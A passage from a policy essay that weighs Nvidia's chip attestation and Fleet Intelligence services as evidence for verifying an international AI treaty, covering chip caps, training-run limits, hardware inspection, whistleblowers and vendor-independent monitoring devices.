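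A treaty could deal with a state that stopped cooperating. In nuclear inspections, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make it a violation in itself. The consequences would then no longer depend on whether Nvidia wanted to keep a customer. But this rule would not help if Nvidia ended the service while both states were willing to continue.

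### What the service adds to different rules

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three goals: finding out where AI chips are, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. Nvidia's services help most with locating declared chips, so their value in a treaty would depend heavily on what the treaty limited.

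An attested list of GPUs cannot show that a declared site is under a cap on chips, because it proves only that the site has at least that many. Suppose the cap is 50,000, and the operator enrols 48,000 GPUs and leaves another 12,000 off the system. All 48,000 pass attestation, although the site is 10,000 over the limit. To detect the excess, inspectors would have to count all the GPUs in the building or measure its electricity use. If each GPU drew one kilowatt, the 12,000 unenrolled GPUs would add 12 megawatts, which a power meter would easily show.

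The service would still help enforce the cap. Because each GPU has its own key, a state could not use copied labels to present the same GPUs at two sites. Sampling could also confirm that the state had not moved declared GPUs to a secret site. Nvidia's services are more useful for the cap than for the other two rules.

The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations and each chip can perform at most 10^15 a second. A site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach the limit, so a reliable chip count would practically rule out a violation there. A site with 50,000 chips could reach it in 23 days, so inspectors would also need to know what those chips had been doing.

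Fleet Intelligence records power, network use and how busy each GPU is. According to Ansari, researchers have used similar readings to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the training. A state could also supply false readings.

A state could also split training into smaller runs. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an openly available language model, could in theory have presented its training as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. To add the runs together, inspectors would have to know which ones contributed to the same model.

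To verify a ban on a kind of workload, inspectors need the code, the data or the model. Fleet Intelligence collects none of these, and an inventory of GPUs would only help inspectors decide where to look. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a rule that limits training on text written by other AI systems. Inspectors could log the training data and apply software that detects such text.

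Attestation could become part of a better method. Baker and colleagues describe certificates in which a chip would sign a statement of the code and data used to produce a particular model. A limited version already exists as open-source software. A state could use these certificates to prove that it trained a model in a permitted way. Proving that it trained no other models would be a much harder engineering problem, because it would also require a system that recorded every workload and that nobody could switch off.

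### Changing the service to suit two governments

Some of these weaknesses come from how Nvidia runs the service and would be fairly cheap to fix. Each state could run its own verifier, a neutral body could run a third, and any disagreement among the verifiers could lead to an inspection. The software largely exists already, so most of the cost would be staff. The states could keep their own copies of Nvidia's signed reference values, and Nvidia could be required to announce every revoked certificate to all of them at the same time. The states would still depend on Nvidia to certify keys honestly.

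Joint control of the landmark servers would be simpler still. A short delay measured by one trusted server is enough to show that a chip is nearby, so each state could rely on its own servers and ignore the other's. If a treaty covered 50 declared sites and each of two states put a server near every one, they would need 100 servers, which would cost $2.5 million a year at the $25,000 that IAPS estimated for each. The inspected state might worry that a connection to every GPU would let data out, but it could pass all messages through a gateway that allowed only a nonce in and a signed reply out.

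Nvidia already publishes its reference values, but a rival state would also need to know that the approved firmware is harmless. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce the reference values together by simulating the startup of a compliant machine in a protected environment. Experts from both sides would have to examine the firmware before they could trust the result. Nvidia would have to disclose trade secrets, and the experts would have to repeat the examination for each update, which might delay urgent security fixes.

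Examining the hardware would be slower. Laboratories can take a chip apart layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, although Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security components to save time. The same sampling calculation applies, so to have a 95% chance of finding an alteration present in 1% of chips, a laboratory would have to destroy about 300. At the study's price of $30,000 per H100, the chips alone would cost $9 million.

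A bad result could cost far more. If the laboratory found a flaw in the circuits that no update could fix, the states might have to replace the chips or stop relying on their signatures. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Alternatives that do not depend on the vendor

Physical inspection works for any make of chip and can reveal GPUs that an operator has not enrolled. Ansari rates it as ready to use but notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. They would also add tamper-evident cameras. To protect its secrets, the host state could have its own staff accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

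Other proposals would put separate monitoring devices around the AI chips. These devices could be much simpler than a GPU, and both states could examine them in advance. Some would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, while others would measure power or heat. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might require one device for every chip, or millions in total. Using one device per server rack would be cheaper but would make cheating easier.

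*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a hash and a time for all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, without requiring the two states to agree on a processor they both trust. If inspectors later asked about a particular week, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. The inspectors could then detect undeclared work without storing the data. The device would not show what chips in another building are doing, and undeclared chips are outside the paper's scope.

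To find hidden sites, inspectors would need information from outside the data centre. The most systematic method would be to track chips from the factory to their destruction and check a random sample along the way. This is practical partly because so few factories can make advanced chips; Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen in 2023. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. Infrared images could reveal the heat of a large data centre, though a state might hide one underground or underwater.

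Staff might also reveal a secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the staff who built the data centres. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret if the treaty protected and rewarded whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI is taking over more of the engineering, so future projects may involve fewer people who could report them.

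### Whether to start from vendor tools

The best reason to start with Nvidia's services is that customers already use them, while most purpose-built devices are still research projects. Chips with stronger built-in controls are unlikely to be widespread before 2032. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which would make it possible to impose such hardware, could decline between about 2032 and 2036. A government that waited for ideal tools might get them too late to require their use.

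Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a chance to test methods that a broader AI agreement could use later. Such tests would show how often honest GPUs fail a check, how many landmark servers a country needs, and how operators try to cheat. These lessons would be useful even if a treaty body eventually rebuilt everything. A pre-treaty inventory would also help inspectors trace older chips, but somebody would have to archive it because Fleet Intelligence keeps data for only 365 days by default.

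The main argument against using a vendor's service as treaty evidence is that it depends entirely on one company, which has to obey one government. If BIS also uses Fleet Intelligence to keep chips out of China, Chinese officials will remember it as an instrument of American policy, and they may reject a treaty tool that resembles it. A service that appears to work might also weaken support for better devices, which have received little research money so far. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, one of the leading designs, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

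This objection applies more to the service than to the underlying techniques. Keys inside chips, signed nonces and timed replies would work just as well if several governments ran the verifiers and landmark servers. Nvidia's cloud service, removable agent and terms of sale are much less suitable as treaty evidence, because a rival state would have to accept decisions it could not check or appeal.

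Nvidia could try shared control with a friendly country first. Malaysia already wants to know which companies buy Nvidia's GPUs, and neoclouds there must now install Fleet Intelligence. The Malaysian government could run its own verifier and landmark servers, choose which serial numbers to check and receive the results at the same time as BIS. If Nvidia or the US government refused to share evidence with Malaysia this way, China would have little reason to expect better terms.
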